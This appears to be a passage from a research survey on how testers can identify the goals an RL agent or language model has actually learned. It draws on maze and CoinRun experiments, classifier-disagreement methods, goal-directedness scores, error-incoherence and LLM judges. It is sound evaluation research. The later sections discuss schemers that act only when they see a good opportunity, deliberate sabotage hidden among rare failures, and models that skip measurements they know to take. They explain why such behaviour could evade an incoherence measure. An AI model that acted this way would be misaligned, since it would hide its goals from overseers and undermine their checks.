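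A tester who wants to predict what the agent will do next needs more, such as the permeable wall test that distinguished "move right" from "go to the wall". Krakovna's doubt still applies to that result, because the simple heuristic "press right and jump over obstacles" would produce it too. The maze experiments are better evidence of a goal, because the way to the corner often leads away from it first, and a rule that always moves towards the corner would get stuck.

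## Where can candidate goals come from?

Testers can draw candidate goals from the training levels, extra models, the agent's recorded behaviour and the policy's internal workings, though any list will be incomplete. The unknown-goal version of MEG also produces a candidate goal, but as a neural network that somebody has to interpret.

### Goals that went together with reward in training

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that correlate with the intended goal in training and are easier to learn. A proxy can be easier because the network picks up its features more readily, or because the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. The proxies in their experiments are of four types, and each suggests a question about the training levels:

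| Type of proxy | Example | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The CoinRun agent moves right | Does the reward always lie in the same direction? |
| Location | A mouse goes to the upper right corner | Does the reward always lie in the same place? |
| Ambiguous appearance | A mouse trained on a yellow line goes to a yellow gem | Which visible features do the rewarded objects share? |
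| Instrumental goal | A mouse collects keys it doesn't need | What must the agent do before it can earn reward? |

A program can answer the first three questions by comparing the moments when the agent earned reward with other moments in the training recordings.

An agent doesn't always learn a proxy that correlates strongly with the intended goal. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each CoinRun level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, although going right would still have brought it close to every training coin. But in the maze of Langosco and colleagues, the agent still learned the location proxy with much more variation during training.

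*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tries to predict which features an agent will come to value. The researchers trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of them further with a different object. To measure each agent's learned preferences, the researchers put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

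Their model gives each feature a value, which training raises, and a salience, which determines how fast the value rises. Suppose shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1. Training on a red cross raises the values of "cross" and "red" in proportion to the squares of these saliences, so "cross" gains four times as much as "red". If the red cross ends up with a value of 5, a blue cross has a value of 4 and a red ring a value of 1. The model predicts that the agent will choose the blue cross over the red ring with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

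The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and values from the first stage persisted after the second. A tester should therefore also list the goals of earlier training stages, even if the last stage didn't reward them.

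The evidence comes from one type of network in one type of maze, with one training run per agent. The model covers only the colour and shape features the researchers gave it, so it could not have produced "go to the corner" as a candidate goal.

Every method based on correlations can miss a goal that the tester did not think of. In Keys and Chests, the top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the mouse has already collected. Langosco and colleagues saw their agent occasionally spend the rest of an episode trying to reach these displayed keys. A tester who thought of "collect keys" might not think of "reach the picture of a key".

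### Models that agree in training and disagree elsewhere

A tester can train several models that all fit the training data and see where they differ, instead of listing features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for image and text classifiers. It describes a classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could be recognising the animal or the background, and testing it on a picture of a cow in the desert would show which.

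DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head has to predict the training labels correctly, but on a second, unlabelled set of data the heads' predictions have to be statistically independent of one another. Someone then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that predicts the most of these labels correctly.

The same idea could work for rewards. Suppose each head predicts from a snapshot of a maze whether the mouse earns reward. The unlabelled set has equal numbers of four kinds of snapshot: the mouse on cheese in the corner, on cheese elsewhere, in an empty corner, and in an empty square elsewhere. A head that has learned "cheese" predicts reward for the first two, and a head that has learned "corner" predicts it for the first and third. Knowing one head's prediction doesn't help you guess the other's, so their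 mutual information, which DivDis minimises, is 0. Two heads that both learned "cheese" have a mutual information of log 2, or 0.69.

Two heads that always contradict each other also score 0.69, because each prediction determines the other. Lee and colleagues chose the measure partly for this reason, since a head and its mirror image rely on the same feature. The unlabelled set therefore needs familiar snapshots as well as new ones. If it contained only the second and third kinds, the cheese head and the corner head would always contradict each other, and the method would push the heads away from the two goals the tester wants to find.

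On a bird classification task where the background perfectly predicted the label in training, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, compared with 34.8% for two separately trained models. Picking the better of those two models raised accuracy only to 36.0%. Training the same model twice may therefore not produce different hypotheses, because both copies tend to learn the easiest feature.

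The method's main limitation is that its unlabelled data must include cases on which the hypotheses disagree. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains a set of models to differ from one another as much as possible, also relies on data from outside the training distribution. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to do without a separate set of such data.

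#### A test on CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to an agent. Its algorithm, ACE, first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought reward. ACE then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information, and produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end or that it was for getting the coin. A person can choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen hypothesis.

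| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses equally | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The two hypotheses match the intended goal and the proxy goal that an ordinary agent follows, which is what a tester would want. But the researchers supplied the levels in which the coin had been moved, so the algorithm didn't have to find them. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE arrives at its hypotheses. The experiment used the hypotheses to train a better agent, not to diagnose the old one.

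#### Searching for levels where the models disagree

To use disagreement for diagnosis, a tester could search for levels that separate the hypotheses and then run the agent there. Let R₁ and R₂ be two reward models, scaled from 0 to 1, and π₁ and π₂ be policies trained on them. V₁(π₂) is the return of π₂ under R₁. A possible fitness function is

disagreement(θ) = [V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂)] × [V₂(π₂) − V₂(π₁)]

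If R₁ rewards reaching the cheese and R₂ rewards reaching the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner scores 0 because both policies do equally well. A maze with a sealed corner also scores 0, because the corner-seeker can't do better than the cheese-seeker at reaching it. If the cheese and the corner are at opposite ends, and each policy earns 0.95 on its own goal and 0.05 on the other's, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

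The tester then runs the agent in, say, the 50 highest-scoring mazes. If the agent goes to the corner in 43, to the cheese in 4 and elsewhere in 3, the corner is the better explanation of its behavior. The search never ran this agent, so it can't have favored mazes where the agent reached the corner by luck. If the agent reached neither in most mazes, it would either be incompetent or have a goal that none of the models learned.

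Reward models may systematically miss the agent's goal. The CoinRun agent's critic, the part of its network that predicts future reward, is similar to a reward model. It assigned high value to the end wall, but the policy went straight through that wall. Training several policies instead of several reward models would avoid this mismatch but take more computation.

### Grouping levels by where the agent ends up

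A tester can also name a goal after the search. A quality-diversity search could use the square where the mouse ends its run as the descriptor and, for each square, keep the maze in which the mouse ends there most reliably. The tester then looks for what the high-scoring squares have in common.

The fitness function has to exclude mice that just get stuck. One way is to run the mouse from ten starting points in each maze, find the fraction of runs that end on the same square, and subtract the same fraction for a simple reference policy. For example, if the mouse finished in the corner from all ten starting points and the reference policy did so from one, the score would be 0.9. A mouse that gets stuck would usually stop in a different place each time and score about 0.1 at most.

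If the high-scoring squares are all near one corner, the tester has found a location proxy. If they are scattered but each lies at the end of a long corridor, the mouse may be seeking long corridors, even if nobody had thought of that goal. The tester should then record it as a candidate goal and test it in new mazes, because almost any small set of squares will have some feature in common.

The archive keeps one maze for each square, so it doesn't show how often the mouse ends up in that square. It also misses goals about what the mouse does along the way, such as collecting keys, and it would put "move right" and "go to the wall" in the same cell.

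A learned descriptor could capture more of the journey. For example, a neural network could learn to compress each run into a few numbers and reconstruct the run from them, and the search could sort runs by these numbers. The tester wouldn't have to decide in advance that the final square matters. But the network would keep whatever helps most with reconstruction, which might be the layout of the walls or the length of the route.

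Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, grouped outcomes to compare agents rather than levels. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and average episode length for each pair.

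Clustering, outlier detection and simple sorting found several one-off cases. Only one of the 512 mice was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than a random mover when both lines had a single primary colour, but strongly favoured purple lines. The researchers didn't have to predict these behaviours, but they had chosen the pairs of objects that revealed them.

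### Reading the goal from the policy

The methods so far infer the goal from behaviour or training data. If the policy is simple enough, a tester can read the policy itself instead. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a policy in the form of a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there lava in front of the agent?", that ends in an action.

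One test used a small grid world called DistShift, where the agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The agent solved the task, but its tree consisted mostly of rules for avoiding lava and for keeping an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, its new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and it solved the new levels.

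The paper presents this as a case of goal misgeneralization, but it looks more like a capability failure, because the agent stopped making progress and didn't competently go anywhere else. Its rules map what it sees directly to moves, so they also fit the device explanation of Orseau and colleagues well. Reading the tree is still useful because it shows that there may be no goal to name.

Most agents aren't decision trees, and translating a neural network into one can change its behaviour. In the spacecraft landing task, an ordinary network scored 241 on average, while small trees made by imitating a trained network scored −197, so a goal read from such a tree may not be the network's goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a thesis that includes the same case study, reports that tree-based models also face significant limitations with images and text.

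#### Using concepts instead of raw images

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) makes image-based games easier to read by turning each frame into a list of objects. The method then calculates relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, and a decision tree chooses the action.

With this design they found a proxy in the video game Pong that they say nobody had noticed before. The opposing paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. When they hid the opponent from an ordinary deep agent, it failed to catch the ball. Maps highlighting the parts of the image that most affect the agent's behavior had shown no sign of the problem.

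Hiding the opponent doesn't show whether the agent's goal is to line up with the opponent's paddle or whether it only uses the paddle to predict where the ball will be. A better test is a version of the game in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, because the paddle stays visible. An agent that wants to line up with the paddle should stay level with it and let the ball go past. But an agent that uses the paddle to predict the ball would probably do the same, so a tester would also need to see what the agent does when the paddle and the ball are equally easy to follow.

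People choose the concepts in advance, so this method can't reveal a goal that depends on anything else. In the experiments, the researchers also gave the agents accurate object descriptions instead of having them extract objects from the images.

#### Looking inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. They found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze.

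To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' numbers with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel could send the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there.

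Editing the network's channels gives stronger evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because the researchers changed what the network represented and the mouse went somewhere else. But they identified the channels by eye, looking for patterns that moved with the cheese, and finding a channel for a goal nobody suspects would be harder. The 11 channels also didn't account for all of the mouse's behaviour, since moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than editing the channels did.

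### Asking a language model

A language model could also propose goals. The tester would give it a description of the game, the reward function and some recorded runs, and ask for 20 possible goals written as short programs that score a run. The tester would then reject goals whose pursuit would have earned little reward in training, and search for levels where pursuing the remaining goals would lead to different behavior.

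A model could easily produce a long and varied list of goals from a description of the task, but the list could still omit the one the agent learned. If the description says the mouse is looking for a yellow line, "reach the line" and "reach anything yellow" are obvious suggestions, but a goal that depends on how the network processes colour isn't. The model might also invent a purpose for a mouse that is stuck. The tester should therefore check the proposed goals, like the utility functions that MEG fits, on levels that were not used to produce them.

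Agents with known preferences would make a good test of the method. For example, a tester could give the language model the training history and a few runs of each agent from the sequential-training experiments, then see how well the goals it proposes predict that agent's choices in the remaining pairs. The fitted model with 57 numbers would be a natural baseline.

### Telling rival candidates apart

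Different methods may suggest different goals for the same behaviour. The tester then needs an experiment that distinguishes between them, as the permeable wall did for "move right" and "go to the wall" in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's predictions of future reward on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

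The policy's proxy, moving right, is the one that predicts where the agent will go. But the critic's proxy still matters if training continues, because the policy learns from the critic's predictions.

#### Was the mouse choosing by colour?

In a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, a mouse trained to reach a yellow line usually chose the gem, which seemed to show that it had learned to pursue colour more than shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The mouse could have chosen the gem more often because it was easier to see.

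They eliminated this difference, made every maze 5 by 5 squares and removed dead ends, so that the mouse never had to cross one object to reach the other. They then trained 100 mice that differed only in their random seeds. Most still strongly preferred the gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line.

A preference for yellow can't explain this, and neither can a preference for lines. The researchers' explanation is that a computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and that each mouse learned to find the line through one or more of these channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so on a black background the objects look like this:

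| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

A mouse that uses only the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer that color. If the line is green, the mouse can see both objects, and if it picks the line it seems to prefer shape. The same rule could produce both choices.

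If the explanation is right, mice that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the gem to a red line. They generally did, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second. One mouse preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so shape may have mattered to it as well.

The experiment also separates preference from competence. A trained mouse took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for a mouse that moved at random, so the researchers used average episode length as a measure of competence and plotted each mouse's preference against it. To estimate how often mice reach an object by accident, they put an invisible object in the maze, and mice on their way to a visible line stepped on it about 20% of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference.

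Changing the random seed can change what a mouse prefers, so the results for one mouse may not apply to another. A tester who retrains an agent should check the candidate goals again.

#### More than two candidates

With many candidates, a tester can compare them in pairs. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* scored each object for each agent, so that the difference between two objects' scores predicts which one the agent will choose more often. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest, where the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of cases. This suggests that most preferences were consistent.

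Sometimes no single candidate goal is right. Mini and colleagues recorded their mouse's choices between the cheese and the top right corner in about 5,000 mazes. Always predicting the cheese was correct in 71.4% of cases. A statistical model was correct in 82.4% using three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, and the number of steps from the junction to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the junction mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the mouse seems to have been more likely to go for cheese that looked close.

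"Go to the cheese if it looks close, and otherwise to the corner" predicts the mouse's behavior better than either simple goal does, even though it resembles the goals with exceptions that a tester would normally exclude as contrived. A reasonable way to decide whether to allow such an exception is to fit the model on some mazes and measure its accuracy on others, as Mini and colleagues did.

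## How do these methods carry over to language models?

The scores described so far need a best achievable return, a program that can check whether the agent reached a goal, and a base rate. People who test language models rarely have any of these. Nobody can compute the best possible reply to a request for legal advice, so nobody can calculate regret exactly. A program that picks words at random almost never writes a usable reply, so using its success rate as the base rate gives a value close to zero for every goal.

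Designers fixed the mouse's intended goal in a reward function, but a language model gets its goal from the prompt, and the next prompt may ask for the opposite. Suppose a model has to pick one of two blocks. Half of the prompts ask for the taller block and half for the shorter one, and the model always obeys. If a tester measures its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with a utility that depends only on the height of the chosen block, the score is 0, because the model picks the taller block half the time, as it would by chance. If the utility can also depend on the instruction, the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that, to measure the full goal-directedness of an agent that takes instructions, the tester has to include the instruction among the variables.

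Their warning against scoring a language model by its own text matters more for longer replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a model that always gives the same 500-token reply to a prompt would score 500 × log 100,000, or about 5,760, whether the reply was a proof or nonsense. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring the text's effects, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests.

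### The model that asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues reported an early example of goal misgeneralization in a language model. They prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for any values it needed. The prompt contained ten example dialogues, each with two unknown variables. The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns. Gopher handled one and three correctly, but asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it answered 8.

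Gopher's instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. In the terms used for mazes, the ten dialogues were non-distinguishing levels, because both goals lead to two questions there. An expression without unknowns is a distinguishing level. Gopher kept the skills it needed, since it could still ask questions and do the sum. It may instead have copied the pattern of the examples, and its behaviour on these expressions doesn't show whether it was doing that or pursuing a goal.

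The example is now mostly of historical interest. Later work has drawn attention to the opposite fault. Everitt and colleagues cite three studies, from 2023 to 2025, in which models failed to ask clarifying questions. That fault is also ambiguous, because a model might not notice that it lacks information, or it might notice and answer anyway.

### Testing the skills one at a time

Everitt and colleagues tried to separate what a model can do from what it bothers to do. Their formula is

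GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average return on a task, R₀ is the average return of a random policy, and R_c is the return of the best policy with the model's level of skill. A model that uses its skills fully scores 1, even if it does the task imperfectly. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and a score above 1 means that the tester underestimated the model's skills.

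R_c is the difficult quantity, and the researchers estimated it by testing each skill separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The estimate works like this:

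1. Ask the model to find the height of a single block, with no other task, and record its error. Repeat this many times.
2. Take a set of blocks from the tower task and add one of the recorded errors, drawn at random, to each true height.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest and note the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and average the results.

In an invented example, the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 centimetres tall. The best two-block tower is 17 centimetres tall, and the other two pairs make 15 and 14, so a random pair averages 15.33. If the simulation picks the best pair nine times out of ten and the 15-centimetre pair otherwise, R_c is 16.8. If the model's towers average 16.2 in the actual task, GD is (16.2 − 15.33) / (16.8 − 15.33) = 0.59. Of the model's 0.8 centimetres of regret, 0.2 comes from poor measuring and 0.6 from skill that the model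 had and didn't use.

The other three tasks were harder. In the first, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires it to think of possible arrangements, evaluate them and choose the best. In the second, it also had to build the towers. One action in five was replaced with a random one, and one status update in five included a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The third added the noisy measurements. The researchers tested eight models on the tasks with three, four and five blocks, running each 30 times.

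Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully, and on the two tasks with measurements their small shortfall could have been due to chance. Most of the other models fell clearly short on at least one task. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, the maximum height of a block.

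That transcript suggests unused skill, because the model wrote down the better course and didn't take it. In general, though, there are other explanations for the gap:

- **Combining skills may be a skill of its own.** The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the larger task. In three of the four tasks, however, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.
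- **The model may lose track in a long conversation.** The researchers tested for this and found that it didn't explain the drop.
- **The model may be pursuing something else.** The formula covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often tune models to keep replies short and finish promptly, and a model that did this competently would skip measurements.

The last explanation matters most for finding wrong goals, and the formula can't confirm it. A tester could treat "finish in few steps" as a candidate goal and then change which behavior serves it, for example by adding a command that returns the average of 20 readings in one step. A model that cares about brevity should use the command and build better towers, while one that doesn't see the point of repeated measurements would have no reason to prefer it.

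Everitt and colleagues also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model stayed far below the return its skills allowed. Shah and colleagues count a better prompt as quick tuning, so by their standard a prompt that closed this gap would have shown that the model was capable all along. The encouraging prompt closed only part of the gap, which leaves open whether the model was capable.

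For a search, the difference R_c − R is a better fitness than GD. When chance and full skill would score nearly the same on a task, GD's denominator is tiny, and ordinary noise can change GD drastically. The difference also takes fairly little compute, because the tester can reuse one set of recorded measuring errors for thousands of new block sets and has to run the model on each set only to get R. This assumes that the new blocks are about as hard to measure as the old ones.

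The method needs tasks that break down into separate skills, and a request for advice doesn't. Everitt and colleagues ran it in March and April 2025, so the scores may not hold for current models. They also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because these models often invented the environment's responses.

Arghal and colleagues, who studied a language model in grids, likewise ran standard capability tests before they looked for signs of a goal. They also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity, to test whether the model's activity contained information relevant to the goal before and after it reasoned. If a model walks away from the goal and no probe can recover the goal's location, confusion is the more likely explanation.

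### Splitting errors into a consistent and a random part

The error-incoherence of Hägele and colleagues needs only repeated runs of the same task. It rests on the formula

error = bias² + variance

In software tasks, for example, a model might write a program 30 times and fail one of its unit tests (automatic checks) in a share p of the runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 1 − p. The bias is the squared distance between this average and a perfect 1, which is p². The variance across the runs is p(1 − p). The bias and variance add up to the error, p. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all tests and tasks, divided by the total error.

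Three invented models show what the measure picks up in a task with ten unit tests:

| Behaviour over 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same three tests every time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails three tests every time, but all ten equally often | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Passes everything in 27 runs, fails everything in 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

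For a single test with failure rate p, the share of error that counts as variance is always 1 − p. A rare failure therefore counts as mostly random, whatever caused it. If the third model deliberately wrecked the program in three runs, it would still score 0.9.

The researchers ran 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified 30 times each. For the multiple-choice question sets GPQA and MMLU, they drew three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples, and measured error with a formula suited to probabilities. They also asked the models about their own attitudes, such as their willingness to be shut down. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and members of the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters.

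Models reason longer about harder questions, which could by itself explain why errors grew more random with longer reasoning. The researchers separated length from difficulty by splitting each question's runs at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same. A second criticism, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the questions could produce this pattern. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two options, while a longer one could support any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more, whichever model was answering.

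Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. Averaging several o4-mini answers on GPQA left the bias unchanged but reduced the variance, which was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. Averaging suits questions better than actions, since an agent usually can't undo what it has done and try again.

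### Does a consistent error mean a wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues treat consistent errors as a sign of a wrong objective. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that consistent errors can come from a lack of ability as easily as from propensity, the post's term for what a model is inclined to do.

The paper's own synthetic experiment illustrates the objection. The researchers trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps. But the smallest networks, which had the most bias, lost the correct path and stalled rather than heading for a different point, so their large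 bias was a sign of incompetence.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, accepted in reply that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. He rejected the charge that the measure ignores deceptive schemers, models that hide a goal of their own, because such a model would consistently produce a result nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. That is right for a model that acts on its goal in most runs. But the third model in the table, a schemer that acts only when it sees a good opportunity and behaves well in the other 90% of runs, would look almost entirely incoherent.

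The measure can also misclassify skill as confusion. One commenter on the critique points out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves from game to game, and comparing those moves with one fixed answer would count the variation as error.

Another commenter, however, argues that a highly capable model with a wrong goal would usually identify the best way to achieve it and have no reason to act differently each time. Random failures are therefore some evidence against a model being a capable agent with the wrong goal, though the commenter calls this evidence extremely weak for much more capable AI. Replying to the critique, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

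Hägele and colleagues split bias further, into the model's deviation from its training objective and the training objective's deviation from what the developers intended. The split helps trace a fault to its source, but goal misgeneralization and systematic mistakes both count as deviations from the training objective.

A tester can use the measure as a first sorting step, then examine the consistent errors. Suppose a model picks option B on a chemistry question in all 30 runs. If it also gets the underlying fact wrong when asked directly, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it knows the fact, the tester can look for a feature that B shares with the model's other consistent errors, such as being the longest option, and shorten B. If the model switches to the new longest option, that suggests it is following a proxy. The measure puts all rare failures at the random end, so a tester who cares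 about sabotage would have to read those transcripts separately.

### Letting a judge read the transcripts

Hägele and colleagues used only tasks with a known target, rather than language models as judges, so that their measurements would be well defined and unbiased. Many failures that worry safety researchers can't be checked against a known target. For example, Shah and colleagues say that InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, learned to be informative even when the information is harmful. No unit test can check for that, so a person or another model has to read the reply.

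Paul Christiano distinguished benign from malign failures and hoped that a strong enough overseer could recognise the malign ones. Automated auditing tools now use language models for part of that job. One model converses with the model under test, and another reads the transcript and scores it against a written rubric. A quality-diversity search over prompts can use this score as its fitness, as MAP-Elites uses a robot's speed.

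The rubric then determines what the search collects. If it asks only how bad the reply was, it has the same weakness as low return, and gibberish can score as high as a harmful plan. Shah and colleagues chose their examples by three requirements that would make a better rubric:

1. The model behaves well in training and badly in the new situation.
2. It visibly keeps clear skills there.
3. There is some non-trivial task at which its behaviour is close to optimal.

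A judge could score each requirement from 0 to 1, and the search could use the lowest of the three scores, so that a terrible reply doesn't score well unless it also shows skill. Gopher's "What's 6?" does well on the first two requirements. Its score on the third depends on whether the judge considers "ask at least one question" a non-trivial task. A tester has to make the same decision about allowable goals in a maze. A judge could also invent a goal to explain a reply when the model has actually broken down, so the tester should check whether that goal predicts the model's replies to new prompts.

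#### Checking the judge against people

Researchers can check the judge's labels against human ones, but the overall agreement rate can mislead when wrong goals are rare. Suppose people label 2,050 failures, 50 as wrong goals and 2,000 as breakdowns. The judge recognises 45 of the 50 wrong goals and mistakes 100 of the breakdowns for wrong goals. It agrees with people on 1,945 labels, or 95%. A useless judge that called everything a breakdown would agree on 98%. Of the 145 failures the first judge flags as wrong goals, only 45 (31%) are real cases.

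The tester needs to know what share of the real cases the judge flags and what share of the flagged cases are real. The second share will probably be lower during a search than on a random sample, because a search that maximises the judge's score also selects transcripts that fool the judge, so people should label the transcripts that the search kept.

A stronger judge reduces these errors, but the transcript it reads records only what a model wrote and did. A model that skips a safety check leaves much the same transcript whether it forgot the check or preferred not to do it.

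### Filtering out missing capabilities

A tester could give the judge fewer failures to assess by first removing those that a missing skill explains. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such skills by comparing a model's failed runs with its successful ones. They designed it to improve agents, but its first stage could serve as a filter.

A language model reads the runs and draws up a list of capabilities, such as retrieving the right customer's record in a customer-service task. It then labels every run for each capability. The capability may be irrelevant to that task, present in the run or lacking. For each capability, TRACE computes two numbers:

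- **Contrastive gap:** among the runs where the capability is relevant, the share of failed runs that lack it minus the share of successful runs that lack it.
- **Coverage:** the share of all failed runs that lack it.

TRACE keeps a capability if the gap is at least 20 percentage points and the coverage is at least 10%. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks. Retrieving the record is relevant in 50 of the failures and lacking in 30 of those 50, or 60%. It is relevant in 30 of the successes and lacking in 3 of those 30, or 10%. The gap is 50 points and the coverage is 30 of the 60 failures, or 50%, so TRACE would keep the capability.

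The 3 successes are also a rough check on the labels. Kang and colleagues define a capability as one or more actions that are necessary for success in some of the tasks. If the labels were perfect, no successful run could lack a relevant capability, so in each of these cases, either a label is wrong or the capability wasn't necessary. TRACE repeats the labelling several times and keeps only capabilities selected consistently, which guards against random errors but not against a mistake the labelling model makes every time.

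After this analysis, TRACE generates practice environments for each missing capability and trains a small add-on to the model in each. This raised the success rate of one Qwen3 model by 15.3 points, to 48.2%, on a customer-service benchmark, and by 15 points, to 41%, on SWE-bench Verified. Describing the capabilities in the prompt, without training, scored 8.6 and 10 points lower than training did. The description alone therefore gained roughly 7 and 5 points, so in some failures the model could probably already do what was missing once the prompt described it.

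The filter would go wrong here because "lacking" means only that the agent didn't take a necessary action. If a customer-service agent had learned to end conversations quickly, it would often skip retrieving the customer's record. Its failed runs would lack that step far more often than its successful ones, so TRACE would list record retrieval as a missing capability. A tester who discarded those runs would lose the failures the search was meant to find.

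Before discarding any failed runs, the tester can test the agent's skills separately, as Everitt and colleagues do. If the agent can't retrieve a record when that is its whole task, the tester can discard the failures that lack this step. If it reliably retrieves the record in that test and skips the step only when a customer is waiting, those runs should stay in the search, and "end the conversation quickly" becomes a candidate goal to test on new tasks.
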